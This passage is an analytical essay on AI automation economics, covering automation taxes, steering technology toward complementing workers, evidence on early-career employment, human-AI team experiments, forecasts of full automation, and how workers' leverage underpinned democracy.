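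A tax of $30 on each automated task would reduce automation from 65 percent to 35 percent by making each firm take into account the losses its automation causes its rivals. A universal basic income or a tax on profits would not reduce automation, because neither changes what a firm gains from automating one more task. Retraining and employee share ownership would help somewhat. An agreement between the firms would fail, since each would gain by breaking it.

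The size of the effect depends on what happens to the money firms save. In the basic model, owners spend none of their profits on the industry's products. When Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas relax this assumption, owners' spending narrows the gap but doesn't close it. With the values above, each firm would still automate about 61 percent of its tasks if owners spent half of their profits on the industry's products, and about 48 percent if they spent nine-tenths. Spending on that scale is implausible for a single industry but less implausible for a whole economy, where everything owners buy counts. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that looking at one industry understates the problem because layoffs anywhere reduce sales everywhere, but owners' spending also raises sales across industries.

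The model also measures losses in money. In the basic version, firms make the same quantity of goods however much they automate, so weaker demand lowers prices. Owners and workers have less to spend, but each dollar buys more, which the calculation leaves out. The paper acknowledges this omission where it considers AI that raises output.

If displaced workers moved into better-paid jobs, the effect would reverse and firms would automate too little. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think this unlikely, because workers displaced in the past have had large and lasting drops in earnings. A sign of too much automation would be profits falling during mass layoffs. They grant that displacement has not yet been large or fast enough to cause this, and they describe their finding as a vulnerability rather than a current crisis. I would not base the case for steering on this model, though it does identify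 an effect that firms have no reason to consider.

### Giving up output for wages

Korinek and Stiglitz make an argument that holds even if firms make no mistakes. They imagine a planner who chooses the economy's technology and cares about how income is distributed. If the planner can redistribute income freely, the best plan is to choose the technology that produces the most and share out the proceeds. If the planner can't redistribute at all, the choice of technology is the only way to raise workers' incomes, and raising them is worth losing some output.

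One of their examples uses tasks. Let A be the share of tasks that machines do, K the amount of capital and L the amount of labour. Output is

(K/A)^A × (L/(1−A))^(1−A)

and workers receive the share 1−A of it. If the economy has 50 units each of capital and labour, the formula gives these results:

| Tasks done by machines | Output | Workers' income | Owners' income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 50 | 50 |
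| 40% | 98.0 | 58.8 | 39.2 |
| 30% | 92.1 | 64.5 | 27.6 |
| 20% | 82.5 | 66.0 | 16.5 |
| 10% | 69.2 | 62.3 | 6.9 |

Firms left to themselves automate half the tasks, which maximises output. If automation is cut from 50 to 40 percent, owners lose 10.8 and workers gain 8.8, so about 18 cents of every dollar taken from owners is wasted. Cutting it further to 30 percent wastes 51 cents per dollar taken. Workers are worse off at 10 percent than at 20 because the economy is so much less productive, so even a planner who cared only about workers would want some automation.

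The first small step, from 50 to 49 percent, wastes only about 2 cents per dollar. Taxes and benefits also waste something, through administration and weaker incentives, so a planner who can use both steering and transfers would do some steering and leave the rest to transfers. In a later version of *Steering Technological Progress*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2025) add costly transfers to the model and find that steering becomes more desirable as the safety net becomes less efficient.

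They give two reasons for not relying on transfers alone. Very large payments may be politically difficult to sustain if many people can no longer earn a living. Jobs also provide identity, pride and meaning. Markets don't price these benefits efficiently, so firms give them too little weight when they choose technology. As workers get richer, the planner would care more about these benefits and less about pay.

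In Korinek and Stiglitz's model, AI assistants that make workers faster can lower wages. If capital and labour are hard to substitute for each other, which Korinek and Stiglitz consider the more plausible case, a planner who wants higher wages should improve machines rather than make workers faster, because faster workers add more to the supply of labour than to the demand for it. The paper suggests that this happened with ride-hailing, but it also lists intelligent assistants among its examples of labour-friendly innovation. Whether such assistants are labour-friendly depends on an elasticity that nobody knows for a new product.

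Korinek and Stiglitz find in the current version of *Steering Technological Progress* (2026) that as technology makes labour less valuable, the benefit of steering grows up to a critical point and then shrinks. If people's work is worth very little, changing the technology can't add much to their wages, and the best policy shifts towards redistribution. In the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Steering AI to Enhance Jobs and Prepare for Future Transformation*, Korinek therefore recommends steering now to buy time, while building institutions that could support people without relying on wages.

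### Nine proposals

Acemoglu and colleagues suggest nine directions for American policy. They think the government has most influence in health care and education, because it pays for so much of both. Public insurance programmes paid for $2.1 trillion of the $4.9 trillion that the United States spent on health care in 2023, and public money covers 92 percent of spending on schools. The government has used this influence before. After a 2009 law paid hospitals to adopt electronic health records and penalised those that didn't, the share of hospitals using them rose from about 10 percent to nearly 100 percent in less than a decade. This shows that governments can get a technology adopted quickly, but not that they can pick one that makes workers more valuable.

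Public agencies would need their own AI experts to use this power well. The federal government also spent close to $3 billion a year on AI research between 2022 and 2024, and some of that budget could go towards studying how people and AI work best together. Some combinations do better than either people or AI alone, while others do worse. The economists would award some of the money through competitive prizes, so officials don't have to pick winners in advance. China backs many competing firms and lets most of them fail, but the economists are unsure whether that would be politically acceptable in the United States.

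Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (June 2026) offers four categories for sorting these ideas. Brakes slow automation to buy time, without necessarily discouraging the use of AI. Steers influence what employers and workers choose. Buffers, such as unemployment insurance, reduce the harm to people who lose out. Shifts change the role of paid work itself, for example through a shorter working week or shared ownership of the wealth that AI produces. Brookings broadly treats the economists' proposals as steers, but the individual proposals are more mixed.

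| Proposal | Type | What it changes first |
|---|---|---|
| Favour tools that support staff in health care and education | Steer | Technology |
| Build AI expertise in government | Support for steers | Officials' ability to judge tools |
| Fund research on collaboration between people and AI | Steer | Technology |
| Award competitive prizes | Steer | Technology |
| Tax hiring and software equally | Steer | Choice of technology, and demand for labour |
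| Enforce antitrust law against dominant AI firms | Steer | Technology, indirectly |
| Give workers a voice in how employers use AI | Brake or steer | Bargaining power |
| Protect workers' expertise from unpaid use as training data | Brake or steer | Bargaining power and incomes |
| Loosen occupational licensing | Steer | Incomes, from established experts to newcomers |

Few employees would willingly train an apprentice hired to replace them, but firms increasingly train AI on records of their experts' work. Ordinary contracts handle this problem badly. The proposal on training data would give workers ownership rights over those records, so they could refuse such use or charge for it.

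For example, the licensing proposal would let nurse practitioners use AI to do work now reserved for doctors. This is expertise-levelling, so nurses would gain and doctors might lose.

Acemoglu and colleagues want antitrust policy to increase competition among the companies that develop AI. This doesn't directly conflict with the layoff model, in which more competition produces more automation, because that model is about the firms that use AI. A country could have many AI developers selling to a few large employers, or a few developers selling to many small ones.

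Worker voice would help most where the organisations needed to carry it out are weakest. According to Brookings, unions represent just under 6 percent of American private-sector workers, and the jobs most exposed to AI are the least likely to be unionised.

### Is this redistribution under another name?

Korinek and Stiglitz acknowledge that their planner accepts a smaller economy in order to move income from owners to workers. The only question is whether technology or a transfer does this at a lower cost. Correcting market failures, by contrast, could raise output and wages together, for example by taxing people and software equally or by stopping firms from adopting worse systems merely to weaken their workers.

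The nine proposals include no buffers, and most of them try to change which tools developers build or employers buy. Worker voice and rights over expertise would change the balance of power even if the technology stayed the same. I don't think this counts against them, since bargaining power is a large part of the safety argument, but their supporters shouldn't present them as ways to get better machines.

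### Can officials choose well?

AEI argues that officials lack the knowledge to predict what a technology will do, and that policy designed around today's jobs could prevent new ones. Few planners would have foreseen that spreadsheets would lead to careers in financial analysis, or that satellite navigation would help launch ride-hailing and delivery apps. AEI trusts private firms more because they have more firsthand knowledge.

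The objection is strongest against taxes or subsidies for particular inventions. To set the ideal tax in Korinek and Stiglitz's model, a government would have to know how an invention affects the earnings of every kind of worker and owner, and how much each needs the money. They acknowledge the practical difficulties and offer their results only as a guide.

Several of the nine proposals need no such forecast. A government can tax labour and software equally without knowing what any program does, and it can block a takeover without predicting which start-up would have succeeded. Prizes and public purchasing need more judgement, but a school system can try a tool in a few schools before buying it for all of them. Brookings' *Workforce policy for the age of AI* likewise favours targeted, adaptive policies over sweeping intervention because AI's effects will be uneven. Private firms' first-hand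 knowledge is also less of an advantage here than AEI suggests, because firms are good at spotting what is profitable, and the complaint is that weakening workers can be profitable.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas warn that if only one country taxes automation, firms may automate abroad instead. They suggest international coordination or border charges like those in carbon policy. This is a serious problem for an automation tax on exporters, but a much smaller one for a tax on schools and hospitals, which have to be near the people they serve. Lower taxes on hiring would also give firms a reason to stay.

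A country that steers AI toward complementing people could still fall behind in developing it. Brookings rejects the idea that any rules will endanger American innovation, but it does not estimate how much particular rules would hold innovation back. The effect probably depends on the policy. Research grants and prizes add to what developers can do, while a tax high enough to stop firms from adopting much better systems would reduce output, as the table of tasks shows.

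### What governments have tried

Hardly any of this was on the federal agenda until 2026. States acted first, mostly by restricting the use of AI. In 2025 Illinois banned the use of AI in place of community college teachers and mental health professionals, and legislators in Florida, New York and Pennsylvania have introduced similar bills. California law defines community college faculty as human. In 2024 the state also passed a law requiring human judgement where algorithms shape sensitive decisions, such as whether a patient gets an insurance benefit, and a politically diverse group of states has followed.

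Brookings notes that many of these laws aim mainly at safety or transparency for the public, and only secondarily, if at all, at protecting jobs. They also cover few workers. Relatively few people ever decided on parole or public benefits, so keeping a person in charge of those decisions can't protect many livelihoods. As the Automator showed, that person might not need much expertise either.

Efforts to steer AI away from replacing workers had made less progress by mid-2026. New York legislators had introduced bills to tax companies that replace workers or to deny them subsidies. Bills in various states would make employers assess the effects of automation before introducing it, or bar them from requiring workers to train AI on their own voice, likeness or art. Hollywood screenwriters had won some protection of this sort through their 2023 strike, without new legislation.

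Brookings reports no results for any of these measures, and results will be hard to get. Employers may blame AI for layoffs they would have made anyway, and jobs that firms never advertise leave no record. A bipartisan bill in Congress, the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, would require employers to disclose layoffs related to AI. For now, researchers must rely on indirect signs, such as layoffs in occupations where AI could do much of the work.

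## Is AI complementing people now, and can that last?

The most detailed evidence of this indirect kind comes from payroll records. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses an anonymised sample from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms employing more than 26 million Americans. The study follows a fixed set of firms, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers, from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups by exposure, meaning how much of the work a language model could do or speed up.

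### Fewer first jobs

Their data show no mass replacement. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment in the sample grew by about 6 percent. Even in the most exposed group of occupations, it grew by about 4 percent.

Workers aged 22 to 25 are the exception. Their numbers fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. If exposed jobs had kept pace with the rest, 110 young people would now hold them for every 100 who did in 2022. Instead 89 do, a shortfall of 19 percent, up from 15 percent a year earlier. Older workers show no comparable gap.

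The shortfall comes from employers hiring fewer young people. Since 2022, young workers in exposed jobs have become less likely to leave or lose them, but so have young workers in other jobs. Base pay has barely changed, although the figures omit bonuses and shares, which matter most in the well-paid jobs that are also the most exposed. If AI is the cause, it has so far made careers harder to start without lowering established workers' base pay.

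Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI is good at codified knowledge, the kind found in textbooks and written procedures, and that it complements the tacit knowledge people pick up on the job. Recent graduates have a lot of codified knowledge but little tacit knowledge, so on this account AI replaces beginners while complementing experienced workers. That can't continue unchanged for a whole generation, because firms that stop hiring 23-year-olds will eventually run short of experienced 40-year-olds. Yet each firm would rather leave the training of beginners to its competitors.

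### Is AI the cause?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive and urge caution, partly because exposed occupations boomed during the pandemic and were already shrinking relative to others before ChatGPT existed. Some of the later fall could be the end of that boom. But by November 2022, exposed jobs had already returned to about where they stood relative to other jobs in 2018 and 2019. They then fell another 17 or 18 percentage points, which a simple return to normal wouldn't explain.

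Education is harder to rule out as an explanation. Before adjustments, employment of young workers did about 18 points worse in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed. Adjusting for the share of people in each occupation who have degrees halves the gap to 9 points. Also adjusting for interest rates and remote work brings it to 8, which is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Graduates may have done worse for another reason, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. Or AI may be reducing their employment because it can do what universities teach, in which case adjusting for education removes part of the effect the researchers want to measure.

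ADP's clients also differ from the rest of the economy. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 13 points in the payroll data but only about 2 points in a large US Census Bureau survey. The two sources match closely for professional, information and financial services, where the gap is above 20 points in both, but differ for education, health and public administration. So the gap is probably real in private white-collar work, but the payroll figure is not a reliable estimate for the whole country.

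Other American studies are inconclusive. A June note from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) cites one study, using data to 2024, that finds employment rising in sectors more exposed to AI. It also cites a study that finds employers hiring fewer young people right after ChatGPT's release, though some of those trends may have begun before the release.

### Danish workers who use chatbots

A better test would compare people who use AI with similar people who don't. This is possible in Denmark, where the statistical office can survey workers through their official digital mailboxes and link their answers to tax records. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024. The workers came from eleven occupations in which chatbots should matter early, including accounting, journalism, software development and teaching.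 Humlum and Vestergaard then compared how users' and non-users' earnings and hours changed after chatbots arrived.

They found no difference. Their estimates rule out average effects larger than 2 percent in either direction two years after ChatGPT's launch. The result is the same for people who use chatbots every day and for those who report large productivity gains. Danish pay is flexible enough for an effect to show up, since most of these workers negotiate with their employers every year.

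Work changed more than pay. About 17 percent of chatbot users had taken on entirely new tasks where employers promoted the tools, and about 8 percent where employers did not. Some of them now check AI output or write rules for its use. Most users who saved time spent it on other parts of the job. Users were also somewhat more likely to change occupation, often moving into IT support or office work. The earnings of those who moved grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers' earnings, but too few people moved to affect the average. These moves resemble the expertise-levelling that Acemoglu and colleagues describe.

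Humlum and Vestergaard also found the American pattern in Denmark, where employment of early-career workers in AI-exposed occupations has fallen. But it has not fallen more at workplaces that encourage chatbot use than at workplaces that don't, which is the best evidence so far against blaming AI for the decline.

### Why the studies differ

The Danish and American findings differ partly because they cover different periods. The Danish records stop in December 2024, when most people used AI by typing questions into a chatbot. The American records run for another eighteen months, during which AI became able to carry out long tasks alone and the gap for young workers widened. A Danish study with data to 2026 might find something different.

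The comparisons also measure different things. AI could reduce employment at users and non-users alike, for example if accounting firms with AI win customers from firms without it, or if every firm postpones hiring graduates because managers expect AI to do the work soon. A comparison between users and non-users would miss this effect. The American method would detect it, because it compares whole occupations, but it would also include the effects of anything else that happened to those occupations after 2022, which comparing users with non-users helps rule out. Together, the results are consistent with a moderate effect of AI on young office workers, or with no effect before 2025.

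Neither study measures bargaining power. A lawyer's pay can stay the same for years while the lawyer's threat to leave becomes less convincing, particularly if employers are reluctant to cut wages.

### What people use AI for

If the direction of AI matters, jobs where people use it to automate work should be doing worse than jobs where people use it as an aid. Testing this requires data on AI use. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite estimates that about half of American workers had adopted AI. In the Danish occupations, about 40 percent of workers had tried chatbots on the job even where the employer offered no encouragement, tools or training. Where the employer offered all three, 93 percent had tried them, but only 28 percent used them daily.

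Surveys like these count users but don't measure whether AI replaces any of their work. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, tries to measure this in an index it publishes. Claude reads samples of conversations and classifies each as automation, where the user hands over a task, or augmentation, where the user learns, checks something or works through a problem with the AI. In the first release, in early 2025, 57 percent of conversations counted as augmentation and 43 percent as automation. But among businesses that connect Claude directly to their own software, Anthropic classified 77 percent of use as automation in September 2025.

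Brynjolfsson and colleagues combine the index with the payroll data. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower for each standard deviation increase in an occupation's automation, while augmentation had no clear association with growth. Among workers aged 41 to 49, more augmentation was associated with growth about 2.4 points faster. More recent releases of the index give similar results. The automation label does fairly well on this partial test of whether such labels predict workers' prospects, which uses employment as a proxy for wages.

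The augmentation label is a less reliable guide to whether AI complements people. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call this kind of use "complementary", but the label classifies conversations and doesn't measure the value of anyone's work. A copywriter who drafts with Claude may be doing the work of two, and the employer may then need only one. Someone who hands Claude a whole report may spend the afternoon on a problem that no machine could solve. The index also covers only one company's products. And automation is most common in jobs where people use AI most, so even though the researchers adjust for overall use, it is hard to be sure that the kind of use matters separately from whatever makes those jobs attractive to automate.

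### Does the person still improve the result?

Experiments can directly test whether a person adds anything to the machine. In 2024 Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. People with AI did better than people alone, but on average did worse than the better of the two working alone. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), working together usually beat both when people were better than the AI, but adding a person usually made the result worse when the AI was better.

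Two of the experiments show this. When classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81 percent of the time, the AI alone 73 percent, and the two together 90 percent. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) describes the other experiment, in which people alone spotted fake hotel reviews with 55 percent accuracy, the AI alone with 73 percent, and the two together with 69 percent. People were worse than the AI at this task and were also poor at knowing when to overrule it.

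Those results mostly concern older systems. The same research group's automated update, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), covers far more studies, including many with generative AI. People with AI still beat people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations across 1,955 results, conventionally a medium-sized effect. They still trail whichever does better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.35 standard deviations. The 2024 figure was 0.23, but the margins of error overlap, so this doesn't prove that people are becoming more of a hindrance. Only 171 results allow the second comparison. Most researchers never tested the AI by itself, so we can't tell whether the people were needed in most of the studies that appear to show AI helping them.

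*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) examines seven studies of medical diagnosis. In three of them, including one on X-rays, doctors and AI together did better than either alone. The AI corrected doctors' mistakes in all seven studies. But in the other four, the AI was better than the unaided doctors, and the doctors did not catch enough of its mistakes for the pair to do better than the AI alone.

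As AI improves, a person reviewing its answers can make fewer mistakes before doing more harm than good. Suppose an AI is right in 73 cases out of 100 and the reviewer catches half its errors. The reviewer fixes 13.5 cases, and so can spoil up to 13.5 of the 73 correct answers, nearly one in five, before the team does worse than the AI alone. If the AI is right in 99 cases out of 100, the same reviewer fixes only half a case, and wrongly overruling one correct answer in 150 would make the team worse than the AI alone.

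Training might help people work better with AI. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalyses the 2024 data and tentatively finds that teams did better when people learned afterwards whether they had been right. Explanations from the AI improved results when people got this feedback and worsened them when they didn't. Many experiments give no feedback, so they may underestimate how well experienced professionals work with AI, since professionals learn over years which mistakes to expect from a tool.

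Workers can still be useful when AI outperforms them at one task. A radiologist whom AI outperforms at reading mammograms still has twenty-six other tasks, and cheaper readings might increase demand for those. But the experiments do undermine the idea that a person working with AI will always do better than AI alone.

### How it ended in chess

Chess is an early example of AI complementing people. IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. The next year Kasparov played a match in which both players could consult a computer, and enthusiasts later organised tournaments for any combination of people and computers. Two American amateurs with ordinary computers won one of these in 2005, beating opponents who included grandmasters with their own computers. Kasparov concluded that a good method of working with the computer could matter more than the strength of either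 the player or the computer.

For some years, teams of people and chess programs were a favourite example of why people would always have a place, but the programs kept improving. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero, which had learned entirely by playing against itself, beat one of the strongest conventional programs. A person who overrules a modern program is now far more likely to spoil a good move than to correct a bad one. Correspondence chess still allows computer help, but nearly all top games end in draws, so the players' contributions rarely affect the result. Human-computer teams could beat computers alone for at least eight years after a computer had beaten the world champion, and perhaps for twice as long.

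Chess is an easy case for machines. The rules never change, everybody agrees who won, and a program can easily play millions of practice games. Teaching a class or running a company has none of these features, so AI could complement people in that work for much longer.

But chess also counts against one argument that AI will keep complementing people. In slides for the World Bank, Acemoglu (2026) argues that human and machine intelligence work so differently that they are more likely to be complements than substitutes. People learn from a few examples and from each other, whereas machines find patterns in huge amounts of data. Chess programs and grandmasters also think very differently, but the difference was useful only while each could see things the other missed.

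People still make a living from chess, because spectators want to watch people play. Demand of this kind could survive any improvement in machines.

### When machines can do everything

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, examines what would happen to wages on the way to full automation, the point at which machines can do every economically valuable task at least as cheaply as people. The paper ranks tasks by complexity and assumes that machines master ever more complex ones. As in the simpler task model, automation pushes wages down and investment in machines pushes them up. In this model, investment raises wages because the remaining human tasks become bottlenecks that hold back everything else.

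A simplified version shows how these forces interact. Let m be the share of tasks that machines can do and k the number of machines per worker. A machine and a worker are equally good at any task that both can do, and the tasks are poor substitutes for one another (an elasticity of 0.5). As long as there are enough machines for all the tasks they can do,

output per worker = 1 / (m²/k + (1−m)²)

wage = (output per worker × (1−m))²

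When there are too few machines for that, some people do the same tasks as machines and earn the same as a machine, which is 1 in these units.

| Tasks machines can do | Wage with 10 machines per worker | Wage with 100 machines per worker |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.3 | 3.9 |
| 70% | 4.7 | 10.0 |
| 80% | 3.7 | 18.6 |
| 90% | 1.2 | 30.5 |
| 95% | 1.0 | 18.8 |
| 100% | 1.0 | 1.0 |

If there are few machines, wages peak early and have nearly collapsed by the time machines can do 90 percent of tasks. If there are many, wages are higher than ever at that point, because the remaining 10 percent of tasks are so valuable. Once machines can do every task, a worker is worth exactly as much as one more machine in both cases.

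The long-run outcome depends on whether the complexity of human tasks has a limit. If it doesn't, machines never automate every task, and wages can rise forever as long as enough of the work is very complex. If too little of the work is very complex, automation can outpace investment and wages can still fall. If complexity does have a limit, machines eventually reach it. Korinek and Suh simulate this happening in five years and in twenty, and wages collapse in both cases.

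A limit seems more plausible than none, since the human brain is finite and some machine could presumably do whatever it does. But we can't infer from this when machines will match it, or whether they will be cheap enough. Some work may also have no such limit, because customers want a person to do it.

In *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), Pascual Restrepo, Acemoglu's co-author on the task model, looks at the world after this point. He assumes that computing power can do all economically valuable work and that its supply keeps growing. The economy then ends up automating all bottleneck work, which is the work it needs to keep growing. People may keep some of the supplementary work, which growth doesn't depend on and which might include hospitality or live performance.

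Nobody will pay a worker more than it costs to have computers do the same work, so wages settle at the value of the computing power needed to replace that person. If that is $80,000 a year and the economy produces $8 million per worker, labour's share of income is 1 percent. If output grows to $80 million per worker and the wage stays the same, the share falls to 0.1 percent. Labour's share tends to zero because computing power keeps growing and the number of people doesn't, though each worker may earn as much as before or more.

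This is much the same situation as in the last row of the table, though it sounds more cheerful than Korinek and Suh's account. Both papers tie the wage to the cost of the machine equivalent of a worker. Whether that wage provides a good living depends on how much computing power it takes to do a person's work, and on what else that computing power could earn. Better software reduces the computing power needed. Korinek and Suh add that wages do worse if growth is limited by something nobody can make more of, such as land or certain minerals.

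Restrepo's title sums up what this would mean for bargaining power. Many people might still have jobs, but if they all stopped working, the economy would keep growing.

### Acemoglu's 5 percent

Acemoglu thinks full automation is too far off to plan around. In 2024 he estimated that AI would take over at most 5 percent of work within ten years, and in the version of his July 2026 essay that Huxiu carries, he explains how he reached that figure. He judged that by the end of the 2020s AI would be able to automate simple office and cognitive tasks amounting to about 20 percent of American work. He then assumed, from the history of electricity and computers, that firms would automate about a quarter of this within the decade, which comes to 5 percent of all work.

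He supports the second step with his experience of dictation software, which he has used for nearly thirty years. In 1997 an injury to both arms made him an early user of Dragon NaturallySpeaking, which could already transcribe ordinary speech with almost 95 percent accuracy. He expected rapid progress, but the company that bought Dragon collapsed in a fraud scandal and later owners turned to hospitals and businesses. By his account, dictation on a personal computer is only slightly better today than in 2000. Electricity also spread slowly. London and New York had central power stations by the early 1880s, but in the 1920s only about half of factories and homes used electric power.

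The first step now looks weaker. Acemoglu acknowledges that AI models have advanced much faster since 2024 than he and many others expected, though he adds that few applications have transformed how firms produce things. The Decoder lists him among the signatories of *We Must Act Now*, which warns that AI could become radically more powerful within ten years. His signature suggests that he isn't firmly committed to the 5 percent figure, though he could have signed the warning while considering that outcome unlikely.

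### METR's measurements

The fastest progress is in tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR gives models tasks, largely in software, that skilled people have also done. It then calculates a time horizon, which is how long a person needs to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and in METR's original results it doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues have since added tasks that take people far longer, and they find in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. If the horizon kept doubling every four months, it would reach a full working year before the end of 2028.

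That extrapolation is about what a model can do half the time, on tasks where success is easy to check. Most employers would want a much higher success rate. Newsroom America reports that models also did worse in METR's tests when success depended on judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Chess was easy for AI because developers can train a model by rewarding correct answers. This is harder when nobody can quickly say what the correct answer is, which is probably why models do worse on tasks that require judgement.

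AI may also be speeding up its own development. METR's researchers examined this inside Anthropic. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), they concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Outsiders can't properly check these findings because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the researchers found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses.

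These measurements make Acemoglu's 20 percent look low as an estimate of how much work AI could do, but they don't refute his forecast, because he is predicting what firms will do and METR tests what models can do. If AI could automate 60 percent of work by 2030 and firms automated only a quarter of that, the result would be 15 percent instead of 5. If they automated half, it would be 30 percent. His forecast now depends almost entirely on slow adoption, and there is some reason to doubt that adoption will be slow enough. Humlum and Vestergaard note that workers have taken up chatbots faster than any earlier technology. But two years of that take-up had no detectable effect on pay or hours in Denmark.

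### What forecasters expect

Forecasts of when machines could do nearly all work vary widely. Between April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel about AI that can do at least 90 percent of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation better than nine out of ten professionals, at no more than five times the cost of a person. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). If it arrives this century, the median expert's date is 2050, with a one-in-four chance by 2039 and a three-in-four chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate prediction, said 2047.

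Multiplying these figures gives roughly a 20 percent chance by 2039 and 40 percent by 2050. Even that milestone falls well short of full automation, because it leaves out physical work and employers will rarely replace a person with something that costs five times as much.

A group of mostly junior AI professionals, described in Epoch AI's review of a forecasting contest, expected AI to do far more, far sooner. Half thought machines would do every task, apparently including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and 90 percent expected this by 2040. They had chosen to enter a contest about AI progress, so they are probably more impressed by it than most. But the senior panel has been too cautious about software tasks, at least. Its median expert expected the longest software task that AI could complete 80 percent of the time to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and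 METR credited a model with just over three hours before the survey had closed.

Asking how the case for complementary AI changes with the time available is more useful than putting much weight on any single date.

### Five years, thirty years or indefinitely

If complementarity lasts only about five years, most efforts to steer AI toward complementing people will come too late. American hospitals took most of a decade to adopt electronic records, even when the government paid them to. New tools for teachers or nurses need years of development and trials before they reach many people. Taxing hiring and software equally could work faster, but the main value of keeping people necessary would be the time to secure, as Mohseni suggests, commitments such as ownership stakes or legal claims on income. A government that expected complementarity to last five years should spend most of its effort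 on securing those commitments.

Thirty years is most of a working life, long enough for the choice of technology to matter in itself. Firms would have time to redesign jobs around new machines, as some have done before. In *Daron Acemoglu on Liberalism, Automation, and the Educated Elite (Ep. 286)* (Conversations with Tyler, 2026), Acemoglu said that Japanese and South Korean carmakers, and to some extent German ones, created many new tasks for workers when they brought in robots, and that American companies didn't. The shortage of first jobs would also be much more serious with thirty years left than with five, because professions such as accounting would need to train another generation.

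The danger in the thirty-year case is that high wages make people complacent. In the right-hand column of the table, wages peak when machines can do 90 percent of tasks, then collapse not long after. Voters and politicians who judged by pay would see the least reason to prepare shortly before the collapse. Tests of what machines can do without help would give an earlier warning than wages.

If complementarity lasts indefinitely, steering becomes a permanent job for governments, like competition policy, and much depends on what work people are left with. Korinek and Suh treat all workers as alike, so in their hopeful scenario everyone benefits from the endless supply of complex tasks. But people differ, and if only one in fifty could do the tasks that machines can't, average pay might keep rising while most workers became easy to replace. If the lasting work is instead work that customers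 simply prefer a person to do, far more people could find some of it, but they would have little leverage, because a strike by chess players, for example, wouldn't stop anything the rest of the economy needs.

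## Does people's political power depend on their work being needed?

Strikes are only one source of ordinary people's influence. Governments have also needed people to pay taxes and fight wars, and have had to worry about revolts. According to one theory of how democracy spread, people won political rights partly because they had this leverage. If AI did most of the work, generated most of the tax revenue and helped suppress revolts, rulers would have much less reason to respect those rights.

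### Why elites shared power

In *Is Democracy a Fad?* (2021), Ben Garfinkel draws on the work of Daron Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson to explain the theory in terms of what elites stood to lose. He argues that democracy threatened industrialists less than it had threatened landowners. In farming societies, the rich owned land that other people worked. Land is easy to divide, so landowners could expect poor voters to take it. A factory is worth less in pieces, and its owner can threaten to build the next one in another country. Industrialists also needed educated workers, so they benefited from publicly funded schools.

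Refusing democracy also became more dangerous. Workers crowded into cities, where protests were easier to organise, and mass armies gave many of them weapons and training. People could resist conscription until they got concessions. With long supply chains, unrest in one place could stop production in others.

Taxes may have given people leverage too. Historians have argued that demands for representation in early modern England and France grew out of monarchs' attempts to raise more money. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross 2001) reviews this argument but also quotes a sceptic, John Waterbury, who saw little sign of this in the Middle East, where heavy taxes led to revolts but not to pressure for democracy.

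Being needed has never been enough to give people political power. Planters in the American South depended on enslaved workers, and the Gulf monarchies depend on migrant workers who can't vote and can be deported. People have leverage only if rulers can't easily force them to cooperate.

### Why the vote, and not just money?

*Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) argues that an elite afraid of revolt gives poor people the vote, rather than just money, because promises of future money aren't credible. Revolution is a serious possibility only in some years. In those years the elite will promise a lot, but once the danger has passed it has no reason to keep paying. The vote gives poor people control over future taxes.

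In an example with invented numbers, a poor person earns 10 a year, and taxes and transfers can add at most 5. A revolution would destroy part of the economy and share out the rest, leaving each poor person with 13 a year. People value next year's income 10 percent less than this year's.

Suppose a revolt is possible in one year out of ten. An elite that stays in power will pay the extra 5 only in those years. One transfer now and a few later are worth the equivalent of about 11 a year, so the poor would revolt. The elite can prevent this by extending the vote, because in a democracy the poor would vote for the transfer every year and have 15. If a revolt is possible in seven years out of ten, however, transfers come often enough to be worth almost 14 a year, and the elite can keep power by paying them.

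In this model, poor people who are organised enough to be a constant threat are therefore less likely to get the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that this may explain why Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of the nineteenth century, set up a welfare state. The model also implies that workers who expect machines to replace them would do better to demand institutions that are hard to reverse, because a promise of future payments is worth little if their leverage is temporary.

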